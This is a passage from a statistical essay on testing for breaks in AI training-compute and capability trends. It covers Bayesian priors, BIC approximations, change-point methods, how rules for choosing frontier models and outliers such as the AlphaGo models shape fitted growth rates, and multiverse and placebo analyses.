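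The probability of a break also depends on the prior odds. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post about a kink in METR's time horizons, suggests starting from odds such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line. With those odds, the probability of a break in the example falls to 54%, and the probability of a break in 2022 falls to 29%.

Dividing the years into months would hardly change the Bayes factor, because each month would get a twelfth of its year's prior probability. In Bonferroni's method, however, every extra candidate raises the critical value. Widening the window to include eight earlier years, each with a ratio of 1, would reduce the Bayes factor from 4.6 to 2.8.

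### A prior on 2022 alone

If the analyst puts all the prior probability for the break date on 2022, the Bayes factor is that year's ratio, 20. A 50% prior probability of a break then rises to 95%.

This is legitimate if the date comes from something other than the series. An analyst who predicted in December 2022 that ChatGPT would bend the trend immediately could use the ratio of 20 without correction, but would also have to accept a ratio below 1 as evidence against the prediction.

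Most people who ask today about a break in 2022 have already seen the charts and know which events became famous. ChatGPT is only one of several events that could have marked a turning point. If the same analyst would have been equally willing to attribute a break in 2020 to GPT-3 or one in 2024 to the first reasoning models, the prior should cover all three years, and the Bayes factor is the average, (2 + 20 + 2)/3 = 8.

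The supposed cause can also imply a different break date. ChatGPT would have affected training compute only after a delay, so an analyst might spread the prior evenly over 2023 to 2025, which gives a Bayes factor of only 2.7. A prior on 2022 would rely on hindsight, because a delayed effect implies a later break.

A compromise is to put half of the prior on 2022 and spread the rest over the other seven years, which gives a Bayes factor of 11. Reporting the whole column of ratios is more useful, because readers can then apply their own priors.

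### The prior on the slope change

Each likelihood ratio is itself an average over possible slope changes, so it depends on how large a change the analyst expects. For a fixed date and a known scatter, let *s* be the standard error of the estimated slope change and *z* the estimate divided by *s*. If the priors on the level and starting slope are wide, then

*R* = √(*s*² / (*s*² + τ²)) · exp[(*z*²/2) · τ² / (*s*² + τ²)]

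The previous section's nine yearly points, with a scatter of 0.3 and a kink at year 5, have *s* = 0.15. An estimate just significant at the 5% level had *z* = 2.45. The table shows the resulting ratio for different values of τ.

| τ (orders of magnitude a year) | A change of one τ multiplies yearly growth by | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
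| 10 | 10 billion | 0.3 |

The data are the same in every row, but the ratio goes from nearly 5 to 1 for a break to about 3 to 1 against it. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on implausibly large accelerations that fit the data poorly, which lowers the average likelihood. With a large enough τ, the ratio goes against a break no matter how clear the break is. Narrowing the prior raises the ratio only up to a point, since a break with a tiny slope change is almost a straight line. The largest ratio for any τ here is 5.0.

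Wide priors on *a*, *b* and σ do much less harm because both hypotheses include these parameters, so the penalties largely cancel. MultiBUGS uses "noninformative" priors for the slopes, which is reasonable when the analyst assumes there was a break and wants to locate it. When testing whether there was a break at all, the same priors can lead the analyst to wrongly rule one out. For training compute, a τ of 0.3 to 0.5 seems sensible, since growth rose from 0.2 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year around 2010.

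### The BIC approximation

BIC offers a way to approximate the Bayes factor without stating any priors:

*B* ≈ exp[(BIC of the line − BIC of the kink) / 2]

Epoch AI used the BIC approximation to obtain its Bayes factor of 5.7 for the ECI. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, call this approximation rough. It corresponds to a prior on the slope change that carries about as much information as a single data point. In the nine-point example, that prior has a reasonable width (τ = 0.46), but the exact Bayes factor is 4.7, while the BIC formula gives 6.7. With 100 points and the same *z*, the two would differ by less than 4%.

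The unknown date causes a bigger problem. Counting it as one more parameter in BIC divides the approximate Bayes factor by √*n*, or about 3.5 for a dozen models. A ratio of 20 at the best date then becomes 5.8, whatever the ratios at the other dates are. In the eight-year example, the correct average would be 3.4 if the other seven ratios were all 1, and 20 if they were all 20.

Raftery (1996) derived a more accurate approximation that an analyst can calculate from standard software output. This improves the ratio at each date, but the analyst still has to average over the dates.

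### Several breaks and online detection

A 1993 model by the statisticians Daniel Barry and John Hartigan allows any number of breaks. It assigns a prior probability to every way of dividing the series into segments and treats each segment's parameters as independent. Erdman and Emerson's R package *bcp* implements the model. The package's RDocumentation page lists a default prior probability of 0.2 for a break at each position. Taken literally, that default implies an average of 3.2 breaks across the 16 gaps between the ECI's 17 frontier models, and only a 3% chance of no breaks.

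The standard version also assumes a constant average within each segment, so it would treat steady growth as a series of breaks. *Multiple change-point analysis for linear regression models* (Loschi, Pontel and Cruz, 2010) extended it to segments with their own trend lines. Fearnhead (2006) showed how to calculate the exact posterior for several breaks. Such methods are efficient because they evaluate each segment separately. This suits unconnected lines better than kinks, in which the second line has to start where the first ends.

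Online detection updates the posterior each time a new observation arrives. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, the number of observations since the last break. For each possible run length, their algorithm does the following:

1. Predict the new observation from the data in the current run.
2. Multiply the probability of that run length by the probability density of the new observation under the prediction.
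3. Assign a share *H* of the result to a new run and the rest to a run that is one observation longer.
4. Add up the results and rescale them to a total of 1.

*H*, the hazard, is the prior probability of a break at each step. Adams and MacKay assumed an average gap of 250 observations between breaks for 4,050 measurements from a borehole and for three years of daily stock returns. They assumed an average gap of 1,000 weeks for a record of mining accidents covering more than a century. Those series were long enough for the data to dominate the prior. With a dozen models, an average gap of 250 observations implies a 5% chance of at least one break, while an average gap of 12 implies 65%.

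Their model also treats the observations between two breaks as independent draws from a single distribution, so it doesn't allow for a trend between breaks. The prediction step can use a fitted line instead, because the algorithm works with any method of prediction. Even with a fitted line, a single surprising AI model could be an outlier or the start of a new trend, and the algorithm can distinguish the two only as later models arrive.

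Irregular release dates cause problems for both approaches. If every gap between models has the same probability of a break, a break is three times as likely in the fourteen weeks that contain the first four models of the ECI frontier as in the following year, which includes ChatGPT's release. An analyst can correct this by making the probability depend on elapsed time, as 1 − exp(−Δ/λ), where Δ is the length of the gap and λ is the average time between breaks. With λ at eight years, the chance of a break is 3% for the fourteen weeks and 12% for the following year.

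The single-kink model handles irregular dates most easily, provided the prior on the kink's location is uniform over calendar time. The MultiBUGS example uses a prior that is uniform over positions in the sequence, which would again put more probability on periods with many releases.

### Outliers and measurement error

Normal errors make large deviations almost impossible, so adding a break that lets the line pass through an outlier greatly increases the likelihood. Student's *t*-distribution has heavier tails, so it allows occasional large errors. Suppose the scatter around the trend has a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units, and one model used ten times the compute implied by the trend. With normal errors, that observation is about 260 times as probable under a line that passes through it as under the old trend. With a *t*-distribution of the same scale and four degrees of freedom,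 the factor is 28. For a model a hundred times above the trend, the factor is 4.5 billion with normal errors and 510 with the *t*-distribution.

Heavy tails therefore limit how much evidence for a break any one model can provide. They also make a real break slower to detect, because the first models on a new trend can be mistaken for outliers. A dozen points contain very little information about how heavy the tails should be, so the tail weight also depends mostly on the prior.

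Measurement error needs a separate term. *Bayesian Measurement Error Model*, in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, treats each true value as an unknown and adds an equation for how the measurement arises from it. If the errors are normal, an AI model's measured score varies around the trend with variance σ² + *sᵢ*², where *sᵢ* is the score's standard error, so more precisely measured scores get more weight.

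In Epoch AI's ECI data, the interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, from January 2022, runs from 94 to 127, and the interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 152 to 158. If these are 90% intervals and true scores scatter around the trend by 2 points, Gemini 3 Pro should get about 13 times the weight of Megatron-Turing NLG. Giving less weight to early models with imprecise scores makes the early slope more uncertain and spreads the posterior for the break over more dates.

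This calculation assumes that errors are independent between AI models, which is doubtful for METR's time horizons. An error in the human time for one task affects every AI model tested on it. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, says that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who completed them. The rest are estimates, and the time horizons of the most recent models depend on them most. If these estimates are too high, the trend will appear to accelerate near the end.

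### Bayesian analyses of AI trends

There appears to be no published Bayesian change-point analysis of training compute or the ECI that states its priors. Epoch AI's 2026 capability report used BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with a break. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) leaves Bayesian models for future work and describes them as fairly unlikely to move the estimates outside their existing confidence intervals.

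The post on METR's trajectories uses a Bayesian model to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. It compares four smooth trends, including steady exponential growth and growth that speeds up. All four fit about equally well, and on choosing between them the author writes, "Your priors rule here." The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the posterior for that date barely moved from the prior. Comparing the prior with the posterior is a useful check for break dates too. The author did not fit a kink, partly because the models took so long to run.

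Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, then fitted one and described the result in a comment on the post. The estimated break was in early 2024, when the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. When stacked with a straight line, the kinked trend received 64% of the weight. Stacking chooses the mixture of models that best predicts omitted data, so 64% is not the probability of a break. Even if it were, the odds would be less than 2 to 1. Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". Korenblit did not state the priors for the break date or slope change, so their effect is unclear.

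Korenblit also modelled the error in the human task times. A *t*-distribution predicted times left out of the fit much better than a log-normal one, scoring −1,097 against −1,165 (higher is better). This supports heavy tails for human task times, but it is little evidence about how AI models scatter around their trend.

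## How the rule for choosing frontier models shapes the series

The frontier rule determines which AI models are in the series before anyone applies a break test or Bayesian model to it. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) started with 276 models from October 2015 to December 2023 and kept the 41 that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

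### What each rule admits

| Rule | A model enters the series if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | it beats every earlier model | One outlier can shut out later models for years |
| Share of the record | it used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder | The same, for a shorter time |
| Top N | fewer than N earlier models were larger | The first N models enter whatever their size |
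| Z-score | it is far enough above the average of models released around the same time | Small models affect the result |
| Residual from a fitted trend | it is far enough above a line through all models | Bends look smaller than they are |
| Named flagships | its developer presents it as a main release | There are few models, and developers choose the names |

Two further methods fill in the days between records. A daily maximum repeats the best score so far until a new model beats it. A daily interpolated series connects each record to the next with a straight line.

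The running maximum is a top-N rule with N = 1. Epoch AI describes it as the default in its own and METR's earlier capability analyses. For training compute, Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate those trends.

Suppose one model uses 100 times as much compute as the frontier trend implies, and the trend then continues at 4.2x a year. Under the running maximum, no model on the trend can enter for 3.2 years. Under the 10% rule, the wait is 1.6 years. Under a top-10 rule, the outlier takes only one of the ten places, so most of the models that would have entered without it still do. When Sevilla and colleagues left out two AlphaGo models, the number of record-setters from 2016 to 2022 rose from seven to nine, because models that had used less compute than those two became records.

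In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) applied the 10% rule to Epoch AI's data and found that growth had slowed. The kinked line had a BIC 32 points better than the straight one. Epoch AI later described Lohn's rule as admitting models "within 10%" of the previous record, which is far stricter if read literally. An analyst needs the exact condition to replicate a frontier series.

A top-N rule can distort the start of a series. If the dataset begins in 2010, the first ten models all enter a top-10 series, however small they are. The series then starts too low, and early growth looks too fast. The analyst can avoid this by ranking models against earlier releases, including those from before 2010, and then cutting the series to its start date.

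Choosing models by flagship name produces very short series. Epoch AI found that the compute of OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9x a year, but with only five models the 90% interval ran from 4.0x to 62.6x. Lohn used the same product line as evidence of a slowdown, because the gaps between the first four versions lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Both descriptions can be correct, since Epoch AI also found that a slowing trend fits these models better. A developer can also change the series by deciding whether a model gets a new version number.

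Missing data can act as an unplanned rule for choosing frontier models. Cottier and colleagues estimated that training costs grew 2.4x a year. Google does not sell its TPU chips, so the costs of models trained on them are less certain. Leaving these models out reduced the sample from 41 models to 22 and raised the estimate to about 3x a year.

### Plateaus and steps in a running maximum

A running maximum can only stay flat or rise. After an unusually good model, it stays flat until the rest of the field catches up, then steps up. Even steady progress produces this pattern if releases are rare. For example, a daily maximum built from the four language models in the first section would stay at PaLM's level for eleven months, then rise 8.4x on the day of GPT-4's release. A program that allows jumps could easily place one on that date, about four months after ChatGPT's release.

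A series that includes only record-setting models has the opposite problem, because a stall produces no data points. If no developer had beaten GPT-4 for two years, the series would have ended at GPT-4 and the fitted slope would have stayed the same. The slowdown would have shown up only with the next record.

A running maximum rises even when there is no progress, because each new model is another chance for a high score. If scores vary at random around a constant average, the expected maximum rises 1.5 standard deviations over the first ten models and only another 0.7 over the next forty. This looks like rapid growth followed by a slowdown. A real upward trend weakens the effect because new models soon beat old records, but the first few records in a series are still unreliable.

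Measurement error adds to the problem. A model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to set a record, so records are overestimates on average. The bias is larger where scores are less precise, as in the early ECI data. If the bias shrinks as scores become more precise, the fitted slope will be too low at first, and part of any later acceleration may come from better measurement.

Daily series make a short record look like a large sample. The 17 models in the ECI frontier become more than 1,400 daily values. Suppose a kink reduces the residual sum of squares by 5%. With 17 points, this improves the fit term in BIC by 0.9, far less than the penalty of 5.7 for two extra parameters. With 1,400 points, the same 5% improves the fit term by 72, against a penalty of 14.5. The kink now appears to have overwhelming support, although the data include no new models. Daily values are useful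 for giving equal weight to equal periods of time, but the analyst must still base any measure of uncertainty on the number of models.

### How selection by residuals hides a bend

A residual-based rule selects models that are far enough above the average or fitted trend of their time. If the fitted trend is a straight line, the cutoff is a parallel straight line, so the rule favours models that follow the line and leaves out models that would reveal a bend.

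Suppose developers release five models a year for nine years. Each year, the five use 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times the typical amount of compute. The typical amount grows 2x a year up to the fifth year and 8x a year afterwards. An analyst fits one straight line to all 45 models and keeps those at least a factor of two above it.

Because the true trend bends upward, the straight line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. The rule therefore selects three models in the first year and three in the last, but only the largest model in the fifth year, for a total of 17 across the series. A kinked line fitted to these 17, with the break in the correct year, gives growth of 2.7x a year before the break and 5.8x after it. The estimated change in slope, in orders of magnitude, is little more than half the true change. Keeping the two largest models of each year would have given the correct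 rates of 2x and 8x.

Selecting models with a rule that doesn't need a fitted trend is safer than fitting a kinked line first, which would build the suspected break into the cutoff.

The Z-score rule compares each model with others from around the same time, instead of using a straight line. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of nearby models. Their paper gives the comparison window as 1.5 years on either side in one place and two years in another.

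This rule can distort the ends of the series. In the middle, a model's neighbours include both earlier and later models, but at the end they are all earlier, and therefore smaller on average. Suppose growth is 4.2x a year, releases are evenly spaced, the window is 1.5 years on either side, and models scatter around the trend by one order of magnitude. To qualify, a model needs about 7 times the typical compute for its date in the middle of the series, about 18 times at the start, and only about twice at the end. The selected series therefore starts too high and ends too low, which makes growth look slower than it is.

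The cutoff can also make a group look more distinct than it is. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by eye, then set a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average to match. They applied it only to models from about 2016 onwards, so it could not show whether earlier years had a similar group. In their data for 2016 to 2022, it selected 20 of 83 models, or 24%. In any normal distribution, 22% of values are above that threshold, so the number of large-scale models is about what one would expect if there were no separate group. A gap in the distribution of compute would be better evidence for a separate group. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction, and they list thirteen models that could reasonably go on either side.

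### More releases raise the maximum

The largest of fifty random draws is usually larger than the largest of ten, so if more companies train models, the frontier rises even when the typical model is no bigger than before. The table shows the expected maximum when models in a given year scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of three.

| Models per year | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above average | Multiple of the typical model |
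|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.9 |

Going from 10 to 50 models a year raises the expected maximum compute by a factor of about 2.3. If the number of models rose this much over two years while typical compute grew 4.2x a year, the maximum would grow about 6.3x a year over that period. Its growth would then return to 4.2x a year. An analyst whose data ended before the slowdown would see only an acceleration.

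This matters for the 2022 question because ChatGPT may well have drawn more companies into the field. The resulting rise in the maximum would be a real increase in the size of the largest available model, but it would not mean that any company had started to scale up faster. With capability scores, some of the rise could also be measurement error, because more models mean more chances for a lucky score.

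Top-N rules are even more sensitive to the number of releases than the maximum is. If an analyst takes the ten largest models of each year, the group includes every model in a year with ten releases but only the top fifth in a year with fifty. The group's average compute is about 4.8x higher with fifty releases than with ten. A running top-10 rule ranks each model against all earlier ones, but more releases raise its cutoff too.

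More frequent releases also raise a daily maximum by reducing its delay behind the trend. Between releases, the carried-forward value lags a steady trend by an average of half the gap between releases. If the gap shrinks from twelve months to three, the average delay falls from six months to six weeks. With growth of 4.2x a year, this raises the series about 1.7x. Epoch AI writes that more frequent releases "mechanically" look like faster progress, and one of its four data preparations uses an interpolated series to avoid this. Interpolation removes the delay, but the maximum still comes from more models.

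An analyst can check for this second effect by thinning the data: drawing ten models at random from each year, building the frontier series from those, and repeating the process many times. If an acceleration disappears in the thinned series, the number of releases probably produced it. Thinning can also hide a real break, because many of the draws will miss the largest models.

### Quantile regression

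Quantile regression, introduced by Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett in 1978, estimates an upper trend without discarding any models. Ordinary regression estimates the average, while quantile regression at the 90th percentile fits a line with about 90% of the models below it. It minimises the weighted sum of the vertical distances to the line, with a weight of 0.9 for models above the line and 0.1 for models below it. As in ordinary regression, the analyst can include a kink in the line and search for its date.

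An extreme model has limited influence on the 90th-percentile line. Making a model that is already above the line ten times larger does not move the line. The line's expected position also stays the same as the number of releases grows, provided the new models have the same spread as the old ones.

A high-percentile trend tracks the frontier reliably only if the dataset's coverage of smaller models stays constant, and it often doesn't. Suppose a dataset contains 100 models from one period, with a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and researchers add 100 much smaller ones. The 90th percentile of the combined set is the 80th percentile of the original models, so the trend line falls by a factor of about 1.7 although nothing has changed at the frontier. If researchers catalogue small models more thoroughly for recent years than for earlier ones, the upper trend will appear to slow. Cottier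 and colleagues raise this objection to both quantile and residual-based selection, since both depend on models outside the frontier.

Quantile regression also needs more data than frontier series usually have. If the scatter is normally distributed, the slope at the 90th percentile has a standard error about 1.7 times that of the slope from an ordinary regression on the same models. With 20 models, only about two are above the 90th-percentile line, and if the line has a kink, there may be only one on each side of the break. The method suits a database of several hundred models better than a list of record holders.

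### 3.7x or 5.3x a year

Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute compares two rules for choosing frontier models on the same data, which covers models released between 2010 and May 2024. Under the old Z-score rule, compute grows 3.7x a year (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x) and doubles every 6.4 months. Under the top-10 rule, it grows 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x) and doubles every 5.0 months. Over the whole period, total growth under the two rules differs by a factor of roughly 180.

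The intervals do not overlap because each one measures uncertainty under a single rule. The bootstrap resamples the models but keeps the same definition of the frontier, so a narrow interval can make the result look more certain than it is.

Robustness checks within one selection rule don't show how much the estimate depends on the choice of rule. When Sevilla and colleagues lowered the Z-score threshold from 0.76 to 0.54, the number of large-scale models rose from 20 to 32, but the doubling time changed only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The top-10 estimate is similarly stable for cutoffs other than 10, yet the two rules give different estimates.

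Epoch AI prefers the top-10 rule because it is less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models, and because it matches the researchers' intuitions about which models are at the frontier. The edge effects described above would produce a difference in this direction, because a Z-score series tends to start too high and end too low, while a top-10 series can start too low. Cottier and colleagues also found that a residual-based rule dropped early models and flattened the trend. It is unclear how much of the gap these effects explain.

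The top-10 rule seems better for studying the largest training runs, because small models cannot affect which models it admits. But if an analyst used the Z-score rule for data up to 2022 and the top-10 rule afterwards, growth could appear to accelerate from 3.7x to 5.3x a year in 2022 with no change in the underlying data. Comparing an old published estimate with a new one can have the same effect.

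### Many defensible analyses

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why such choices matter even when an analyst runs only one test. They distinguish what they call fishing, which is trying many analyses and reporting the best, from running a single analysis whose details depend on the data. An analyst who does the second may be honest, but would have made different choices if the data had looked different. The p-value is calculated as if the choices would have stayed the same.

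An analyst who sees GPT-4 far above the trend might call it the start of a new era. If the next few models had fallen back to the old line, the same analyst might have called GPT-4 an outlier and removed it. Each decision makes sense on its own, but an analyst who can choose between them after seeing the data has two chances to read random variation as support for their story. Choosing the large models by eye and then setting a threshold creates the same problem.

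Gelman and Loken add that the problem would not be huge if real differences and samples were large and measurement errors were small. The acceleration around 2010 comes closer to meeting these conditions than a break in 2022 would.

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, point out that choices about how to exclude and code raw data produce many possible datasets, each of which can lead to a different result. They propose running the analysis on all the reasonable ones. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to the method, observe that researchers can often defend these choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

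A small grid for training compute shows how quickly the possibilities multiply:

- five frontier rules: running maximum, 10% of the record, top 10, Z-score and OpenAI's flagship GPT models
- four start dates: 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018
- two outlier policies: keep or remove the AlphaGo models
- three model forms: straight line, kink and jump

This makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 120 analyses, which use 40 versions of the series with three fits each. One of the three fits is a straight line, which has no break, so comparing the other two with it gives 80 comparisons. If no break existed and each comparison had a false-alarm rate of 5%, four of the 80 would be significant on average. The chance of at least one is hard to calculate because the analyses share most of their data, but it is well above 5%.

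Some of the 120 analyses are duplicates. The first GPT model appeared in June 2018, so all four start dates give the same flagship series, and removing the AlphaGo models does not change it. Only three of the 24 flagship analyses are therefore distinct, which reduces the total to 99. Adding three alternative end dates would quadruple the full grid to 480.

### Reporting the results together

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) develops a way to present such a grid. The analyst lists all the reasonable specifications (complete sets of analytical choices), plots their estimates, and tests them jointly. A specification is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. For example, using the top 11 models nearly duplicates using the top 10, but using the running maximum does not.

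Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a published claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Critics had attacked it in four letters, each proposing a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable specifications. Most gave an estimate in the predicted direction, but only 37, or about 2%, were statistically significant in that direction. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. The full set of results showed that the finding was weak, but didn't settle which critic was right.

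In a specification curve, the upper panel shows the estimates in order from lowest to highest. Below each estimate, marks show which choices produced it. If the highest estimates all come from one frontier rule, their marks for that choice all fall in the same row.

For AI trends, an analyst could build the curve as follows:

1. Write down the grid before fitting anything, and remove invalid or duplicate combinations.
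2. For each remaining series, record the best break date, the growth rates before and after it, and the improvement over a straight line.
3. Plot the change in slope in order of size, with the choices marked below. Plot the break dates as well, since forty series could all contain a break but disagree about the year.
4. For each rule, report the range of results across all other choices.
5. Simulate databases with no break, run the whole grid on each, and compare the real curve with the simulated ones.

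The last step corresponds to the joint test of Simonsohn and colleagues. They shuffled the hurricane names to remove any real link with deaths, then reran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. Shuffling the release dates of AI models would remove the trend along with any break, so the analyst needs the straight-line simulation used for break tests. The simulation has to include models below the frontier so that every rule can select from the same artificial database.

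The analyst can then count, for example, how often the simulated grids contain as many significant breaks as the real one. This accounts for the overlap between analyses, because the simulated grids have the same overlap. The percentage of specifications that favour a break is much less informative, because adding near-copies of one rule can raise or lower it.

### Placebo dates

A specification curve can show that a break is robust, but testing whether the break is connected with ChatGPT also requires comparing dates. The analyst fits a break at November 2022 and at many placebo dates, when nothing relevant is supposed to have happened, then checks where November 2022 ranks. If a break in March 2021 or August 2023 fits equally well, the analyst has little reason to connect the change with ChatGPT.

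Suppose an event took place in year 5 of the nine-point series that ends in an outlier. A kink in that year looks like a large acceleration, but its F statistic ranks only third among the five candidate years, behind years 6 and 7. The comparison between years should use F or a *t*-statistic, because the slope change alone can be very large near the end of a series.

Short series limit what a placebo test can show. With five candidate dates, even the best has a rank-based p-value of 1 in 5. Testing every month instead of every year helps only up to a point, because all dates between two consecutive models divide the data the same way. A series of 17 models with at least three on each side of the break has only 12 possible divisions. For a jump model, the lowest possible p-value is therefore about 8%, even if the analyst tests hundreds of days.

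The ECI frontier has no new record between March 2022 and March 2023. A jump in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, therefore fits exactly as well as a jump in May 2022 or January 2023, and no test on this series can distinguish between them. A kink can give slightly different results for these dates, but only because the fitted lines meet at a different point.

Real breaks at other dates complicate the comparison. If growth in training compute slowed around 2018, dates near 2018 will rank highly and make a break in 2022 look unremarkable. The analyst can start the series after 2018, which discards earlier data, or include the earlier break in both models and test whether adding another improves the fit.

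When an event is expected to have a delayed effect, the analyst should use placebo windows instead of single placebo dates. For example, if ChatGPT could have affected training compute at any time between late 2022 and late 2025, the analyst should compare the largest F statistic in that window with the largest in other three-year windows. A series from 2010 to 2025 contains only about five non-overlapping three-year windows.

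## Training compute before 2022: how two AlphaGo models bent the trend

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers published five analyses of the growth in training compute, based on largely overlapping lists of models. One found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, and another found that it took more than two years to double. Much of the disagreement comes from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two 2017 versions of DeepMind's Go program that used far more compute than contemporary models. They steepened the fitted trend while they were among the newest points in the data, and flattened it once later models were added.

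### OpenAI's fifteen systems

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000x in about five years. Its main chart is titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. An early version of the post, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months.

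OpenAI chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. The fifteen included image classifiers, speech and translation systems, and programs that played Atari games, Dota 2 and Go. The post contains calculations for eleven of them, and a twelfth figure, for AlphaGo Zero, can be derived from the 300,000x ratio. The table shows straight-line fits to these twelve systems, each dated by when its paper first appeared. The last column extends each line to May 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

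| Systems in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time | Compute implied for May 2020, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 12.8x | 3.3 months | 35x |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 9.8x | 3.6 months | 7x |
| Without DQN | 9.9x | 3.6 months | 16x |
| Without either | 7.5x | 4.1 months | 3x |

Without AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time is still 3.6 months, so that model alone did not create the fast trend. DQN, DeepMind's Atari player from 2013, influences the slope about as much as AlphaGo Zero does, because a low point near the start of a series also steepens the fitted line. DQN used roughly 200 times less compute than AlexNet had a year earlier, so it hardly met the criterion of using a lot of compute for its time. OpenAI left out a 2014 translation model because it used only modest compute, although that model used nearly 700 times as much as DQN.

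AlphaGo Zero used about 30 times the compute that the trend line through the other eleven systems implies for October 2017. Epoch AI's far lower estimate, which apparently leaves out the simulated games, would put it at about one-eighth of the compute the line implies.

In 2019, OpenAI added older systems to its chart, starting with the perceptron of 1959. Their compute had doubled about every two years. The combined chart has a break in 2012, but that is also where the older data end and the original data begin. Sevilla and colleagues later preferred 2010, mainly for historical reasons. Training on graphics chips was already common by then, and speech researchers were starting to adopt deep learning.

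OpenAI saw several reasons why the 3.4-month trend could continue, including new AI chips and ways to use more chips in parallel. It wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

### Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3

Three years later, Alex Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. Lyzhov estimated that the compute of the largest training run doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

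Sevilla and colleagues attribute to Lyzhov a doubling time of more than two years. If anything, that is too short. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 are 31 months apart, so a 1.5-fold increase in training compute between them, taken literally, gives a doubling time of more than four years.

A growth rate calculated from two models depends heavily on the choice of the first. The line through OpenAI's other systems implies about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for a large model in October 2017. From that level, compute would have grown about 60-fold by GPT-3, or 4.9x a year, doubling every five months. That is still slower than OpenAI's rate but close to the rates later studies found for the whole decade.

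The last column of the table above similarly shows that most of GPT-3's apparent shortfall depends on two of the twelve systems, AlphaGo Zero and DQN. The line through all twelve overshoots GPT-3 by a factor of 35, but without those two it overshoots by only a factor of three. The twelve also scatter around their line by more than a factor of ten, so even a 35-fold miss is only about one standard error of the forecast. This comparison somewhat understates Lyzhov's case, because the largest model of its time should normally be above a line fitted to the average.

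The estimates for the newer models were uncertain too. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, Lyzhov first calculated 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as for AlphaGo Zero. A commenter pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards that hold several chips, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10²². Someone else had earlier calculated 2.4 × 10²⁴, which suggested that the trend was roughly on track, but Lyzhov thought they had misread DeepMind's description of how it shared chips among the many versions of the program. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, so whether the trend appears to have ended by 2019 depends on which estimate is used.

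### Why one outlier can steepen or flatten a trend

The effect of an outlier on a fitted slope depends on its position in the series. If a model lies a distance δ above the trend, it changes the slope by

Δ*b* = δ · (*tᵢ* − *t̄*) / Σ(*tⱼ* − *t̄*)²

where *tᵢ* is the model's date, *t̄* is the average date, and the sum runs over all models. The change is positive if the outlier comes later than average and negative if it comes earlier. An outlier exactly at the average date raises the whole line without tilting it.

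Suppose one model is released each year, compute grows 4.2x a year throughout, and the 2017 model uses 30 times the compute that the trend implies. A fit to 2012–2018 gives growth of 5.4x a year, while a fit to 2016–2022 gives 3.3x. An analyst who compared the two would wrongly report a marked slowdown. A fit to 2012–2022 gives the correct 4.2x, because 2017 is the middle year.

OpenAI's data ended shortly after the AlphaGo models, so those models could only steepen its trend. In a series that starts in late 2015 or 2016, they are near the beginning and flatten the trend.

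### Splitting off the large-scale models

Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile the earlier results by fitting separate trends to large-scale and regular-scale models, which they separated with a Z-score threshold of 0.76. Compute for the 72 regular-scale models doubled every 5.7 months. For the 16 large-scale models it doubled every 9.9 months, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. The paper's count of large-scale models varies between 16 and 20.

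They also fitted trends to OpenAI's original period and to the years after it. The table gives the doubling times in months, with the number of models in brackets. The large-scale figures start in September 2015.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |
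| Whole period | 5.7 (93) | 5.7 (72) | 10.7 (19) |

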